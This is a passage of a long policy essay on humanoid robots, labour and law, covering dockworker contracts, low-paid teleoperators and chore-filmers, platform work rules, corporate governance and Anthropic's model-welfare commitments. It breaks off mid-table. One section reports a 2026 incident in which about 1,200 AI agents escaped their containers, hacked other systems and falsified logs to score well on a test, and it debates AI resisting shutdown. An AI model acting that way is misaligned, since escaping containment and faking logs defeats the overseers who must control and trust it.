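Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts already have the kind of power over automation that Hyundai's union asked for in January. The contract between their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, and the port employers runs until September 2030 and bans fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and protections for workers. The union won this contract after striking for three days in October 2024 and threatening to strike again.

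The difference is mostly in bargaining position. Hyundai can introduce Atlas in Georgia first and build more of its cars there. A port employer can't move the harbour, and one contract covers the docks from Maine to Texas, so shipping companies have few other places to unload. The union can also enforce the contract by arguing in arbitration that a specific machine breaches a specific clause, which it could not do with a promise to share information.

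The contract's clause on fully automated equipment might not keep out a humanoid, because it defines such equipment as working without human interaction. A robot that a person abroad sometimes steers by remote control arguably doesn't meet that definition. It would then count as semi-automated at most, and the union would have to rely on its right to agree staffing. A union that copies the clause for a warehouse would do better to require that any remote operators belong to the workforce the contract covers.

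The United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union at the Detroit carmakers, is asking for a share of the gains from automation. At the union's convention in June 2026, its president, Shawn Fain, named AI and robotics as growing threats to manufacturing jobs. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* explains that the union objects less to the technology than to who profits from it. Members could take their share as higher pay or shorter hours. Unlike a ban, this approach gives employees a reason to help make the robots work, but it does nothing for people who no longer have a job there. General Motors installed about 50 robot arms, which aren't humanoids, at a Detroit plant while 1,300 workers were still laid off, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026). The union has not yet won its demand, and its contracts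 with the Detroit carmakers run until April 2028.

In Germany, humanoids have arrived with little public conflict. ClubAlfa's *Humanoid robots are taking over car factories* reports that BMW is testing AEON, a humanoid from the technology company Hexagon, in Leipzig. Schaeffler is starting with box handling in Herzogenaurach and a test of near-full-scale operations in Schweinfurt. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics told Chea that German unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them.

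Bieller represents the robot industry, and the evidence for her view is thin. Chea's article gives two examples of European carmakers that met no resistance, BMW's trial in South Carolina and a Mercedes-Benz trial in Hungary. Both took place outside Germany, so they don't test German law. A small trial also threatens few jobs, so a works council has little reason to oppose it. But there may be little resistance because the German system works as intended. A council that hears about a robot early, has an expert to advise it and can insist on compensation has less need to announce that no robot will enter. Employees' seats on the boards of large German companies may also help. Schaeffler's full worldwide rollout will be a better test than the first two sites.

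None of these agreements mentions humanoids. Hyundai's refers to physical AI and robotics, and the dockworkers' to automated equipment. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society, has shown the most specific official interest. It set up a study group for an opinion titled *How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026), but it can only advise the EU. General wording is probably better for employees, because an employer could avoid a clause about humanoids, like a tax on them, by buying robots of another shape. An agreement does need to be specific about the effect on people, for example by setting a minimum number of staff on each shift or a right to retrain before the employer cuts a post.

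### Whose interests these powers serve

Every power described here belongs to employees, their representatives or a public authority that protects people. A German conciliation committee must weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees concerned, and has no reason to consider the robot's interests. Safety law treats the robot as the source of danger. If a robot could suffer, a rule requiring it to stop whenever somebody presses a button might hurt it, but no safety inspector would have the authority to ask whether it did.

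A union that won a limit on robots' hours would incidentally help any robot that found its work unpleasant, but its members could just as easily benefit from robots working longer hours. Night work is unpopular and bad for people's health, and a works council has a say in when employees work. A council might agree to the introduction of ten humanoids on condition that they take all the night shifts. That would be good for the staff, and with present robots it would wrong nobody. But if the robots found the work unpleasant, the council would have bargained for them to do more of it.

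The operators abroad are in a similar position, though they can certainly suffer. They work for the maker's subcontractor, so they can't vote in the warehouse's works council election or its union's ballot. The German council could at least learn about them, because an employer must inform it about people who work in the business under somebody else's contract. It is uncertain whether this duty covers someone who works there only by operating a robot remotely. Even if it does, the council has no duty to improve the operators' pay, and the employees it represents might prefer that the firm stop using the operators.

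## The human labour behind humanoid robots

A works council or union represents the staff of one workplace, but much of the human work behind a humanoid robot happens elsewhere. Before the robot goes on sale, people demonstrate movements to it, and others film themselves doing housework or factory jobs so that it can learn from the recordings. Once it is in use, operators like those in the invented warehouse take control when it gets stuck.

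### How the work gets into the robot

To demonstrate a task, a worker usually puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses hand controllers to move a real robot's arms, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Engineers then train a model to predict the worker's next movement from the images, and the robot tries the task by itself. Inter Press Service's *Who Actually Builds the Data That Makes Robots Work* (2026) explains that engineers don't have to convert this data, because the worker moved the actual robot, but each task takes hundreds of repetitions. In Shanghai, a worker in a headset and an exoskeleton spent days opening and closing a microwave door, according to SBS Swiss Business School's *Hidden labor behind humanoid robots* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) reports that China has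 more than 40 state-owned centres where people train robots.

Companies can collect recordings from ordinary homes because filming needs no robot. A worker straps a phone to her head and washes the dishes. Other people label the objects and movements in the video, and engineers work out how a robot's hand could copy a human one. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that the Californian company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. One of its vice presidents thinks developers need billions of hours, though he sells the footage and so has an interest in a high estimate. At its present rate, Micro1 would take about 520 years to collect one billion hours.

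Teleoperating a humanoid robot completes a task and produces training data. The US company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for about $20,000 and offers remote help with tasks it hasn't learned. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes the procedure. The owner books a session and gives the operator access by voice or phone. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body, while lights on its head change colour to show that a person is in control. 1X can then retrain its software on a recording of the session. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, regards these recordings as the company's most valuable data, according to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*.

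Each teleoperation session should therefore slightly reduce the need for later ones. The operator is paid for the session but gets no share of what the robot later earns without her. Børnich expects teleoperation never to disappear completely. Alexander Koch's company, Tau Robotics, rents out cleaning robots in San Francisco. He thinks it will need no technicians from about 2028 or 2029, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*

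### Low pay and no pay

Tesla advertised in 2024 for people to demonstrate movements to its Optimus robot. They had to be between 5 ft 7 and 5 ft 11 and able to walk for more than seven hours a day, according to Fortune (2024). DigiconAsia reports that some developed neck and back pain and severe motion sickness. They were still among the best paid. The table's other sources are the Russian outlet The Insider, summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review, and NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026).

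| Work | Place | Hours | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating movements for Tesla | United States | Seven-hour shifts | $25 to $48 an hour | DigiconAsia |
| Filming chores for the agency Instawork | Los Angeles | Two hours of footage | $80 | Los Angeles Times |
| Filming chores for Micro1 | Nigeria | At least 10 hours a week | $15 an hour | The Insider, Yang |
| Supervising robots in Japanese shops | Philippines | Not reported | A few hundred dollars a month | DigiconAsia |
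| Packing aprons with a camera on | Karur, India | About 9 to 6, six days a week | $90 a month, with no reported extra for filming | NPR |

Workers' pay seems to depend more on where they live than on which of these jobs they do. A Tesla worker on the lowest rate earns about as much in two shifts as a Filipino supervisor may earn in a month.

Pay that is low by American standards can be good elsewhere. The Nigerian in the table is a medical student, and $15 an hour is good money where he lives. He has more reason to complain about secrecy, because Micro1 doesn't name its clients and its workers don't know what will happen to their videos. Hourly rates can also overstate what workers earn. The founder of Objectways, an Indian-American data company, told Yang that only about half the footage his contractors submit is usable. If a company paid only for the footage it accepted, $15 an hour would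 become about $7.50. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on online gig work and found that platforms similarly leave workers unpaid while they learn the tools or wait for tasks.

Shoba Kirubakaran, the worker in Karur, earns about 38 cents an hour, counting breaks, for packing aprons. Her employer has also had her wear a camera three times, and she learned that the footage was for training robots only when NPR's reporter told her. Other Indian workers sign up for filming and receive an hourly fee. Kirubakaran produces something a robot developer will pay for, apparently gets no share of the price, and can hardly refuse after ten years in the only job she knows. Her case fits the idea of unfair advantage better than any in which workers are paid for filming. Her job may be safe for a while, since the head of Objectways expects robots to cost more than people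 in India.

Customers can supply data without payment too. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X would ask NEO's first buyers to let operators see into their homes to collect training data. According to the company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can always opt out. If that works as described, owners have a choice that Kirubakaran didn't have, and they benefit when the robot improves. Their guests and children haven't consented, although 1X promises to blur people in the picture. Figure AI plans to gather household data on a larger scale with the property company Brookfield. The main questions there are whether residents can refuse without losing anything and whether they get paid if they agree.

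Low-paid operators also change the Hyundai union's calculation. An Atlas that works 18 hours a day with its own supervisor loses money at Korean wages, but it would save the employer about 200 million won a year if the supervisor earned $300 a month, roughly a twentieth of the Korean salary. If remote control were as fast as working by hand, even a humanoid with no autonomy could be very profitable, and the employer would in effect be hiring manual workers abroad.

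### How common the practice is

These reports prove that the practice exists, but they can't show what share of humanoids depends on it. Journalists look for striking cases, and most of the figures come from companies that want to seem large or to make their robots seem autonomous. The figures for Micro1 also conflict, as The Insider puts the company's whole collection at tens of thousands of hours, less than Yang reports for a single month. Micro1 may have grown quickly between the two counts, or one of them may be wrong.

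Demonstrations are also poor evidence. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, based on a year inside a robotics lab, describes a speaker who asked his humanoid for a hug on stage while a hidden operator controlled its every movement. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, and five had no label either way. Three of those five came from Boston Dynamics, and a missing label doesn't prove that somebody was controlling the robot.

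Even the people involved can disagree about how much humans control a robot. A Tau customer said a person controlled her cleaner completely, while Koch says that AI controls the robots and technicians step in. Lawmakers can get clearer answers, as when Waymo's safety chief told the US Senate in 2026 that the company's driverless cars rely on remote staff in the Philippines in situations they can't resolve. No legislature appears to have asked humanoid makers for similar information, such as the number of operators per robot or the share of working time under human control.

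### New rules for platform work

1X's operators are employees who work at its California headquarters, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Ordinary US and Californian employment law therefore protects them. People who film chores are usually contractors, and two new instruments could help them.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. If the facts indicate that the company directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. If Micro1 had a contractor in Italy, the company's filming instructions, task lists and ten-hour weekly minimum would all help her show control. She could bring the case herself,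 a union could support her, and the authorities must act if they suspect that a company has misclassified someone. The directive would apply even though Micro1 is American, because it covers work done in the EU wherever the company is based.

Whether she can use these rights yet depends on her country. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444, 2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Germany hadn't published a draft law by late November, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). A worker generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has put it into national law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but any fine goes to the EU rather than the worker.

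The second instrument, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), is global. Member states, employers and unions adopted it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8. It covers online work, self-employed people and subcontractors. Governments must make sure a worker's classification follows the facts of the job, but the convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only consider it for the self-employed.

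The Convention takes effect a year after its second ratification, so it can't come into force before June 2027, and it binds only countries that ratify it. The National Law Review reports that the government of the US, Micro1's home country, voted against it, while the government of India, Kirubakaran's home country, abstained.

Neither instrument would help Kirubakaran much even if India adopted both. They protect people whose paid work a platform organises, whereas she has an ordinary factory job and nobody appears to pay her for the filming. Ordinary wage law doesn't help either, since the filming adds no hours to her working day.

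### Rights over the recording

Data protection law is better suited to protecting a worker who is filmed, because it doesn't depend on a contract or a wage. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for using footage of someone it can identify. An employee's consent often doesn't count, since she may be afraid to refuse. She can ask for a copy of the footage or for its deletion, complain to a data protection authority and claim compensation for harm. But she has no right to a fee, so a company that has a valid legal ground and informed her properly could still use the footage without paying her.

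The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU wherever the people in their data live, so Kirubakaran could complain to a German authority from Karur if a German robot developer trained its software on her footage. She would first have to find out about the training. A company that gets personal data from another source must normally tell the people concerned, but not if this would take disproportionate effort. If the developer were American, she would probably have to rely on India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, whose main duties were not due to take effect until May 2027.

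The Platform Work Directive adds stricter limits, barring platforms from using automated monitoring to process private conversations or to collect data when someone isn't working. Data protection authorities enforce these limits and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR. But the limits concern how a platform monitors its workers, and a video of a worker folding laundry is mainly the product she sells. They would matter more if software also used the video to score her.

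Companies can avoid strict laws by recruiting elsewhere. According to the Israeli news site Kikar, the delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays its couriers to film chores, but did not offer it in California, New York, Seattle or Colorado, which have tougher rules on privacy and gig work. If those rules were the reason, they kept residents from being filmed on poor terms but also denied them a chance to earn the income.

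### An operator in Manila and a robot in Germany

Suppose the invented warehouse is in Germany, the robots' maker is American and the operator works for a subcontractor in Manila. Under EU rules on cross-border contracts, an employee normally keeps the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works, whatever law her contract names. Because the operator works in Manila, she can claim the Philippine minimum wage but not the German one.

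German law would protect someone who carried totes in a German warehouse, but it probably doesn't protect a worker abroad who moves them by remotely operating a robot. She could argue that she works where the robot is, but a court would probably disagree, because remote workers generally count as working where they sit. The Platform Work Directive supports this reading, since it covers work "performed in the Union by an individual". The US wage act doesn't apply either, because Congress excluded work done at a workplace in a foreign country.

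The ILO Convention would improve her position slightly. Under it, the law of the country where the work is performed should "preferably" govern the terms. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a company therefore can't use a contract clause to send workers to a distant court they can't afford. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and this is a generous reading of a weak word, but the Convention separately requires easy access to remedies. It also obliges each country that ratifies it to regulate both the platforms operating and the people working on its territory. If Germany and the Philippines both ratified it, each would have duties within its own territory. The Convention would apply only if the maker or subcontractor counted as a platform, which is likely if software assigns each stuck robot to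 an operator.

Inspection is divided in the same way. Philippine labour inspectors can visit the subcontractor's office and check pay and hours, but have no power over the warehouse or the maker. German inspectors can enter the warehouse, but they can't give orders to an office in Manila. Neither authority would see the whole arrangement unless the two shared what they found.

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act of 2021 offers a way round this. It requires large companies to look into labour abuses among their suppliers, and a federal agency, BAFA, enforces it. The operator could complain to BAFA from Manila. Because she works for a subcontractor of the supplier, the warehouse company would have to act only once it had solid indications of a breach, which her complaint might provide. The warehouse company in this example is too small for the Act to apply, but a carmaker using the same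 robots would not be. The Act covers forced labour, serious safety failures and pay below the local legal minimum, but not the gap between a lawful wage in Manila and one in Germany, which is the employer's main reason for hiring her.

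## Company rules and corporate governance

A company can legally run its robots all night and pay their operators abroad only the local minimum wage. Its directors largely decide whether it does more than the law requires.

### Whom directors answer to

Directors owe duties to the company and, in Delaware, where most large US listed companies are registered, also to its shareholders. They must make decisions carefully and not put their own interests first. Courts rarely overturn an informed decision made in good faith, so a board may keep staff it could replace with robots if it can connect this to the company's long-term interest. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's highest court made Ford Motor pay a large dividend after Henry Ford had said he wanted to share the benefits of industry with workers and customers. But the judges let him build the factory that would employ more people, because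 they did not consider themselves business experts. The ruling probably has more effect on how directors explain their motives than on what they decide.

Company law gives employees little they can enforce. More than thirty US states let directors consider employees' interests, but generally don't give employees a right to sue. British directors must consider those interests, but they owe that duty to the company, not to employees.

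A robot has even less protection, because it is one of the assets the directors manage. A board that let managers wreck $200,000 machines for fun would breach its duty, but that duty protects the robot's value to its owner. If a night shift earned more than it cost in wear, the same duty would favour running it, whatever the robot felt. The firm in the invented warehouse only rents its ten robots, so protecting their value is mainly a matter for the maker's directors.

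When directors breach their duties, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but some companies have made that very difficult. Tesla, which makes the Optimus humanoid robot, is registered in Texas and in 2025 adopted a rule that only shareholders who together hold at least 3% of its shares can bring such a suit. At a market value of $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock.

### Charters, shareholders and employee directors

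Several other arrangements can bind a company more tightly.

| Arrangement | Who outside management can enforce it | Can the company drop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Public purpose in the charter | Shareholders with enough stock | Yes, if the board and a majority of shareholder votes agree |
| Shareholder proposal | Usually nobody, since most are advisory | Yes |
| Employee seats on a German supervisory board | Courts, if employees or unions apply | No |
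| Due diligence on suppliers | Public authorities | No |
| Condition in a robot's lease | The other party to the lease | No, but the two parties can change it together |
| Advertised promise | Consumer authorities, sometimes customers | Yes, for the future |

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) explains that such a company must report on its progress at least every two years, but that no law requires an independent audit. The report goes to shareholders, and the Delaware Code doesn't require the company to publish it unless its charter or bylaws do.

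The sixteen people who lost their work in the warehouse would count as materially affected if the firm were a public benefit corporation, but they couldn't sue. Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) limits such suits to shareholders who own at least 2% of the company, alone or as a group. In a listed company, stock worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%.

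Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, shows how much the listing matters. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion in November. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that is $22 billion, so listing cut the shareholding needed to sue by a factor of about 11,000. Many of Anthropic's own employees probably hold enough stock to meet the new threshold. Microsoft almost certainly does too. It bought shares alongside the offering, and its AI chief thinks Anthropic should do less for its models.

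A shareholder who sued would still have a weak case. According to CNA's summary of Anthropic's filing, the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about how to balance the three interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit charter could have let them refuse. Such a charter would also let a board keep its staff rather than save money by replacing them with humanoids, but nobody could easily force the board to keep them.

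Delaware's definition of a public benefit covers "entities" and "interests" as well as persons, so a robot manufacturer could name its robots' welfare as a purpose in its charter. Anthropic has not done this for Claude, and its charters name only humanity as a beneficiary. Willison (2026) compared them and found that the 2021 version promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions for humanity's long-term benefit.

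The change of wording also shows that a charter purpose can be changed. Directors propose an amendment and shareholders vote on it. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on key matters. Those four directors and the founders could probably rewrite the purpose together. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that ordinary shareholders have no say in how the company is run.

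Shareholders in other listed US companies can at least put a proposal to a vote. Under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, a shareholder who had held $2,000 of stock for three years could submit one. In 2024 a proposal from the union federation AFL-CIO asking Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines won about 37% of the vote. A union pension fund could ask a humanoid maker to report how many operators each robot relies on. The board could ignore the proposal even if a majority supported it, though boards are usually reluctant to do so. The company may also be able to keep the proposal off the ballot by arguing that it concerns ordinary business. In late 2025 the federal regulator stopped giving its view on most of those disputes.

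A company with more than 2,000 employees in Germany must give employee representatives half the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. The shareholders' side normally provides the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. A company with between 500 and 2,000 employees must give employee representatives a third of the seats. The board must also require its consent for some kinds of transaction, which could include large purchases of robots.

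Unlike works council members, employee directors must act in the interest of the company and keep its secrets. They may learn of a plan for 2,000 humanoids years in advance and be unable to tell their colleagues. Their presence doesn't seem to slow investment. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform that ended the one-third rule for some new companies. Those with employee directors had more capital per worker, paid no better and outsourced less. If the same holds for humanoids, employee directors won't stop companies from adopting the robots, but they may make companies less likely to outsource the operators' jobs.

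Unusually, Volkswagen's employees can block a new or relocated plant, because they hold half the seats on the supervisory board and a special statute requires two-thirds of the board to approve one. A similar rule at Hyundai would have given the Korean union a say over the Georgia plant where Atlas will start work. The union's collective agreement did not give it one. A company can't abolish these rights, but while it is still small it can reorganise as a European company, a form that tends to freeze employee representation at its existing level.

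### Suppliers, leases and advertising

Germany's supply-chain law already lets an operator in Manila complain to a German agency. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will impose similar duties on companies in other EU countries and on foreign companies with large sales in the EU. Lawmakers have cut the directive back heavily. It now starts in July 2029, covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and no longer creates an EU-wide right for victims to sue. Its list of rights includes an adequate living wage, which could help an operator whose legal minimum wage is too low to live on. The list does not cover the replacement of workers by machines or the treatment of the machines themselves.

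The maker of a rented robot could use the lease to limit the hours the customer runs it, or to require the customer to tell its staff when a person abroad is controlling it. Normally only the maker and the customer could enforce such terms, though many legal systems let a contract give rights to an outsider, such as an employee or a union, if it does so clearly. Neither side has much reason to want these terms. At Agility's listed prices, renting its Digit robot saves money only if the robot works more than one shift, so a maker that capped its robots at eight hours a day would lose customers to one that didn't.

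Consumer law can also hold a company to its voluntary public statements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian activist sued Nike over its public claims about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that the state's false advertising laws could apply to those claims, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories. EU rules that apply from September 2026 expressly cover misleading claims about a product's social characteristics, which include the working conditions of the people who make it.

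These laws are best suited to cases where a company hides its human operators. In 2025 US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by claiming that AI completed its purchases when people in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. A maker that sold a teleoperated humanoid as autonomous would run a similar risk. But these laws protect whoever relied on the claim, usually a buyer or an investor. The operators would gain only some publicity, and the maker could comply by disclosing their role, without raising their pay.

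### What Anthropic has promised its models

The most detailed rules any company has published on how to treat its AI apply to software, not robots. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* reports that Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in September 2024 to study what it might owe its models. The company announced a research programme the following April. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic begins research into whether advanced AI could have experiences*, Fish said that he and his colleagues had given estimates from 0.15% to 15% for the chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the current model, was conscious.

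In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document that it uses to train the models. It calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and lists some precautions:

- Some models can end a conversation with an abusive user in the company's own chat app.
- Anthropic will keep the weights of every model it has released or used heavily, for as long as the company exists, unless for example the law requires it to delete them.
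- Before retiring a model, it will interview the model and record its preferences about future ones.

Anthropic also raises the labour complaint directly in the constitution. It compares Claude to an employee who believes in the company's work, but concedes that Claude differs in its rights and freedoms, its compensation and the kind of consent it has given. The constitution offers Claude no wage and no right to leave. Anthropic wants to know if Claude would prefer not to work for it, but would weigh that against its commercial strategy. It apologises for any unnecessary harm and writes that it "cannot promise" Claude a future in which people treat AI with appropriate care. These statements are close to what Bradley and Saad say about Emma, but they come from a company in a position similar to OpenMind's.

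The newest rule, in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, has banned customers from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" since 12 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, not frustration, dark fiction or research. Ending the conversation remains the main way to enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), though the policy also lets Anthropic suspend an account.

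If Claude ran the ten warehouse robots, this ban would not shorten their day. Eighteen hours of carrying totes is sustained, but it isn't needless, because it has an obvious purpose. The parts of the policy that would matter more protect people. A qualified person would have to be able to watch the robots and stop them at any time, and a controller independent of Claude would have to limit the robots' speed and force. If the maker also used Claude to set the operators' shifts or pay, a person would have to review each decision, and the operators would have to be told that AI was involved. The policy has no specific rule against passing a human operator off as an AI, though it bans the reverse.

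Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the company's rules and promises on a model's behalf. Anthropic's own team enforces the *Usage Policy*, which the company reserves the right to update. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution makes the company's decision-making processes the final authority. If Anthropic deleted the weights it has promised to keep, an outsider could at most argue that the promise had misled customers or investors.

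IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors that its models may have or develop "forms of sentience or moral status", which might lead regulators or campaigners to restrict its business. A model's moral status is therefore a possible cost to shareholders, and a board with ordinary duties would have to treat it as one.

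### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks even these modest steps are dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that Anthropic trains Claude on a text that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, then treats it as a reason for caution when Claude repeats that uncertainty. He also argues that Anthropic teaches Claude to act like a person, which leads people to see it as one. His third criticism is that consciousness probably requires a living body that works to keep itself alive, which a language model lacks.

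His main worry is control. He argues that a system more capable than people will be hard to contain, and harder still if it has learned that it may have rights which people are violating. He cites an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to score well on a test, broke out of their containers, hacked other systems and falsified their logs. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had imprisoned them unfairly. He told Reuters, in CNA's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*, that this kind of training would make Claude much harder to control or shut down.

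Suleyman is right that a model's statements about its feelings prove little when its maker has trained it on what to say about them. But Anthropic's case for caution rests on more than those statements. According to Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*, a 2024 report that Fish co-wrote with the philosopher David Chalmers and others argues that dismissing the possibility of conscious AI takes great confidence in a narrow set of views on some of the hardest questions in science and philosophy. Suleyman relies on the neuroscientist Anil Seth for the view that consciousness is probably biological, but Transformer reports that Seth has also said it would be unwise to rule out conscious AI altogether.

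The argument about control is harder to answer. In the constitution, Anthropic does ask Claude never to clearly and substantially undermine legitimate efforts to oversee it, even if Claude rejects the reasons given. Anthropic therefore tells Claude in the same document that it may matter and that it should accept being switched off. Whether a model can safely learn both is an empirical question, and comparing models trained with and without the welfare passages would test it better than the hacking incident does. The agents in that incident escaped in pursuit of a test score, which suggests that a model can be hard to control without any beliefs about its rights. Salib and Goldstein would add that an AI with no protection has the most to gain from resisting.

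Most of the measures Anthropic has taken do not make a model harder to stop. Keeping a model's weights makes shutting it down less final, and a ban on cruelty restrains the customer. A company could adopt both without mentioning them in training. Suleyman proposes something similar. He wants companies to keep speculation about an AI's inner life out of training, assess the question separately, and publish the results for public review, according to The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026). This approach would address much of his worry about control and still leave room for welfare rules, although he also rejects any entitlement to welfare.

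The risk is more physical with a humanoid, because a robot that had learned to regard its stop button as an injustice would be working a few feet from the four remaining employees. The obvious precaution is a stop button that works independently of the robot's software, and none of the welfare rules discussed here would prohibit it.

### What humanoid makers publish

None of 1X, Figure, Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree appears to have published a rule on how customers should treat a robot for the robot's own sake, or a commitment to the workers its robots replace.

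The policies that humanoid robot makers publish cover safety, weapons and privacy. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility, Unitree and three other companies signed an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help customers do so. Unitree asks buyers to use its humanoids in a friendly and safe way, out of concern about injury to people. Figure rules out military work in its founding plan. The company also predicts that the cost of labour will fall until it equals the price of renting a robot, and presents this as a benefit to everyone who buys things. It sets out no plan for the people whose pay would fall.

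Robot makers can defend saying nothing about the treatment of robots, because a promise to be kind to them might mislead buyers into thinking the machines can feel. Their silence about workers is harder to excuse, because they sell robots to replace labour. They can correctly say that the customer decides whom to dismiss, and they can add that many factories can't find enough staff. But a maker knows how many operators its robots need and what its contractors pay them, and could publish both figures. One reason not to is that, after *Kasky v. Nike*, a company that makes no claims about its workers faces less legal risk than one that makes favourable claims and fails to meet them.

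### A committee that can stop the work

Robot makers could copy the internal review used by laboratories that experiment on animals. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act requires most of these laboratories to have an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee with at least three members, including a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution. Laboratories with federal health funding need at least five members, including one who is not a scientist.

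The committee reviews each experiment before it starts. It can demand changes, refuse approval or suspend work under way, and the institution's managers can't approve what it has refused. It also inspects the animals' quarters every six months. The institution has to report any suspension to the government, so managers can't settle the matter privately.

The committee system has well-known weaknesses. The head of the institution appoints the members, and in 2012 Lawrence Hansen and colleagues found that about two-thirds of committee members at leading US institutions were animal researchers. For a 2001 study, Scott Plous and Harold Herzog asked a second committee to judge 150 proposals that another had already judged, and the two agreed no more often than chance would predict. The committees also mostly consider how to reduce an animal's pain, and seldom whether the experiment is worth doing.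 The Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, so a private laboratory that uses only those animals and takes no federal money doesn't need a committee.

A robot committee would belong at the manufacturer, because engineers there decide during training whether a damage signal only registers damage or works more like pain. Its members could include an engineer from outside the product team, a scientist who studies sentience, a representative of the operators and someone with no tie to the company. Before each new model, the committee would ask whether the training gave any reason to suspect suffering, and whether an inexpensive precaution would remove the doubt. For a robot such as Digit, this review could take an afternoon. The committee could also ask whether the people in the training videos had agreed to appear in them, which would probably give the operators' representative more to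 do.

The bigger difference is that the law requires animal committees. In 2022, a majority of the voluntary AI ethics board at Axon, the US company that makes Tasers, voted against a trial of Taser-carrying drones. A few weeks later the company announced plans for such drones anyway, as a response to school shootings. Nine board members resigned and Axon paused the project, so the board had some effect, but only through resignations that effectively ended it. A humanoid maker could likewise overrule or dissolve a committee it had set up voluntarily. American universities can't do that with their animal committees, partly because they would lose their federal research money. A government that subsidises humanoid development could make a similar committee a condition of its grants.

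## Surveys and experiments on rights and pay for robots

A government would need some public support to require robot makers to have a review committee or to limit robots' working hours. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly asked Americans about protecting AI systems and robots, mostly imagined future ones. The answers depend heavily on whether the question is about cruelty or pay.

### More support for protection than for pay

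Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, about 11 possible rights. Participants rated statements about future robots or AI programs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then spent about a minute and a half reading cards meant to correct a misconception, such as the belief that only humans can have legal rights, and rated the statements again. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the rights.

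| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
|---|---|---|
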